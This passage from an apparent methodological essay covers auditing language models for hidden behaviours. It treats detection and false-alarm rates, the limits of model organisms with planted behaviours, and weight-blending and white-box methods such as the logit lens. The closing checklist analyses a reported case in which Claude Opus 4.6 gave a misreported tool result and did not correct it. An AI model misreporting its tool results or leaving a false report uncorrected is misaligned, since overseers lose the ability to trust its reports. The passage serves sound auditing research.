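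| Result | Models with the behaviour | Models without it | Chance that a model with this result has the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| One negative | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Two negatives, independent searches | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| Two negatives, second search always repeats the first | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

A negative result lowers the chance that a model has the behaviour from 10 percent to 4.5 percent, which is useful but far from proof of absence. An independent second search with the same error rates finds 60 percent of the 40 models that the first one missed, leaving 16. But if the second search shares the first one's flaw and so misses the behaviour in all the same models, it adds nothing.

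Real pairs of methods usually fall in between. If the second search found only 10 of the 40 models the first missed, and its false alarms were still independent of the first's, there would be a 3.6 percent chance that a model with two negative results had the property.

The 10 percent is a judgement, and other people may start from a different figure. The investigator can help them by reporting how many times more often a positive result occurs when the behaviour is present than when it is absent, which here is 0.60/0.05, or 12. Someone who started at 1 percent would end at about 11 percent after a positive result, instead of 57 percent. Mayo rejects this way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses and would ask only how well the search could have exposed an error. Both approaches need the detection and false-alarm rates.

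How much a positive result tells us depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the rate were 1 percent instead of 5, a positive result would imply an 87 percent chance that the model has the behaviour. If it were 20 percent, the chance would be only 25 percent. A benchmark in which every model has a planted behaviour, such as AuditBench, can't measure this rate. Sheshadri and colleagues required their agent to make ten guesses after every run, so the agent would presumably list ten behaviours for an ordinary model too. To measure false alarms, a benchmark would need to include ordinary models and let the agent answer "nothing found".

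### From model organisms to unplanned behaviours

A detection rate like the 60 percent figure usually comes from tests on model organisms, because researchers know which behaviours they trained into those models. Applying it to an ordinary model assumes that unplanned behaviours are about as easy to find as planted ones.

Biologists make similar inferences when they study flies or mice to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one difficulty with this the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mouse is a good stand-in for a person, a researcher needs to know that the relevant mechanism is similar in both. But if she knew how the mechanism worked in people, she would have little need to study the mouse. Steel proposes comparing the two only at the stages of the mechanism where they are most likely to differ.

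Common ancestry gives biologists some reason to expect similar mechanisms in related species. A model organism made from a language model is likewise closely related to the ordinary model it started as, so the two probably process language in much the same way. But this is no reason to think that the planted behaviour resembles one that arose in ordinary training. The organism is more like a mouse with a transplanted tumour than one whose tumour developed by itself. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) makes the comparison with biology and says that such models offer experimental control rather than representativeness. Results from model organisms still need to be checked in real use.

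A researcher following Steel's advice would look first at how the behaviour got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They trained 61 small model organisms with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour mostly showed it about equally often.

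They then tried four white-box methods, including activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows the tokens the model would favour if it had to answer from a middle layer's activation. How easily these methods revealed a behaviour varied greatly with how the model was trained. The most realistic training method added the behaviour to data from the model's original training, and often produced models that were harder to interpret than those made the usual way, by further training a finished model. Models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another organism's responses were generally much harder still to interpret.

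The experiments covered models with only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. But they show that equally strong behaviours can have very different detection rates. If a search finds 60 percent of planted behaviours but only 20 percent of unplanned ones, a negative result lowers the chance that an unplanned behaviour is present from 10 percent to 8.6 percent, rather than to the 4.5 percent implied by the detection rate for planted behaviours.

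Model organisms can also make methods look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training had damaged some released organisms in ways that the usual check missed, because it measures only how often the planted behaviour appears. Some had lost general knowledge or conversational ability, and others wrote reasoning that was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens generally worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities.

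Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that an organism keeps its general abilities, and that its text and activations look natural, as well as confirming that it shows the behaviour. None of the eleven earlier projects they reviewed had reported all of these checks. They also suggest blending the organism's weights with the original model's:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*ₜ

Here *W*₀ and *W*ₜ are the model's weights before and after training in the behaviour, and *q* is between 0 and 1. A smaller *q* keeps the organism closer to the original model but weakens the behaviour. This method damages the organism less, but it assumes that a realistic organism should resemble the original model in everything except the behaviour. A behaviour that develops during months of ordinary training may be connected with many other things the model has learned.

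Auditors have found unplanned behaviours, such as Claude's language switching and its misreported tool results, which shows that the methods can work outside model organisms. Their detection rate there is unknown, because nobody knows how many other behaviours the same audits missed.

### What a report of findings must state

To judge a finding, readers need to know what the investigator asked, what she compared, and how often her methods give wrong results. The table applies these requirements to Claude's false report.

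| What to state | For the misreported tool result |
|---|---|
| The question and its foil | Why Claude reported 491 rather than 492 |
| The model and the conditions | Claude Opus 4.6, with a rigged tool and instructions describing its output as hidden from the user |
| The rival explanations and the evidence that separates them | A cached answer or planned deception; signs of deception appeared only once Claude had given the false result |
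| Which methods could share an error | The activation oracle and the NLA both began as copies of Claude |
| Detection and false-alarm rates, and where they come from | How often the same tools find a plan to misreport in models trained to have one, and how often they suggest one in models that don't |
| How widely the investigator searched | The number of scenarios and tools she tried, including those that showed nothing |
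| The use the explanation is good enough for | Reducing similar errors, but not predicting whether Claude would deceive someone for gain |
| What remains open | Why Claude did not correct the report |

The wording of the conclusion should match these entries. "Claude did not deceive the user" is too broad, because it also covers Claude's failure to correct itself and any plan that the tools missed. The evidence supports the narrower statement that Claude's false result came from an answer it had already calculated, and that the auditors found no sign of a plan to deceive before Claude gave that result.
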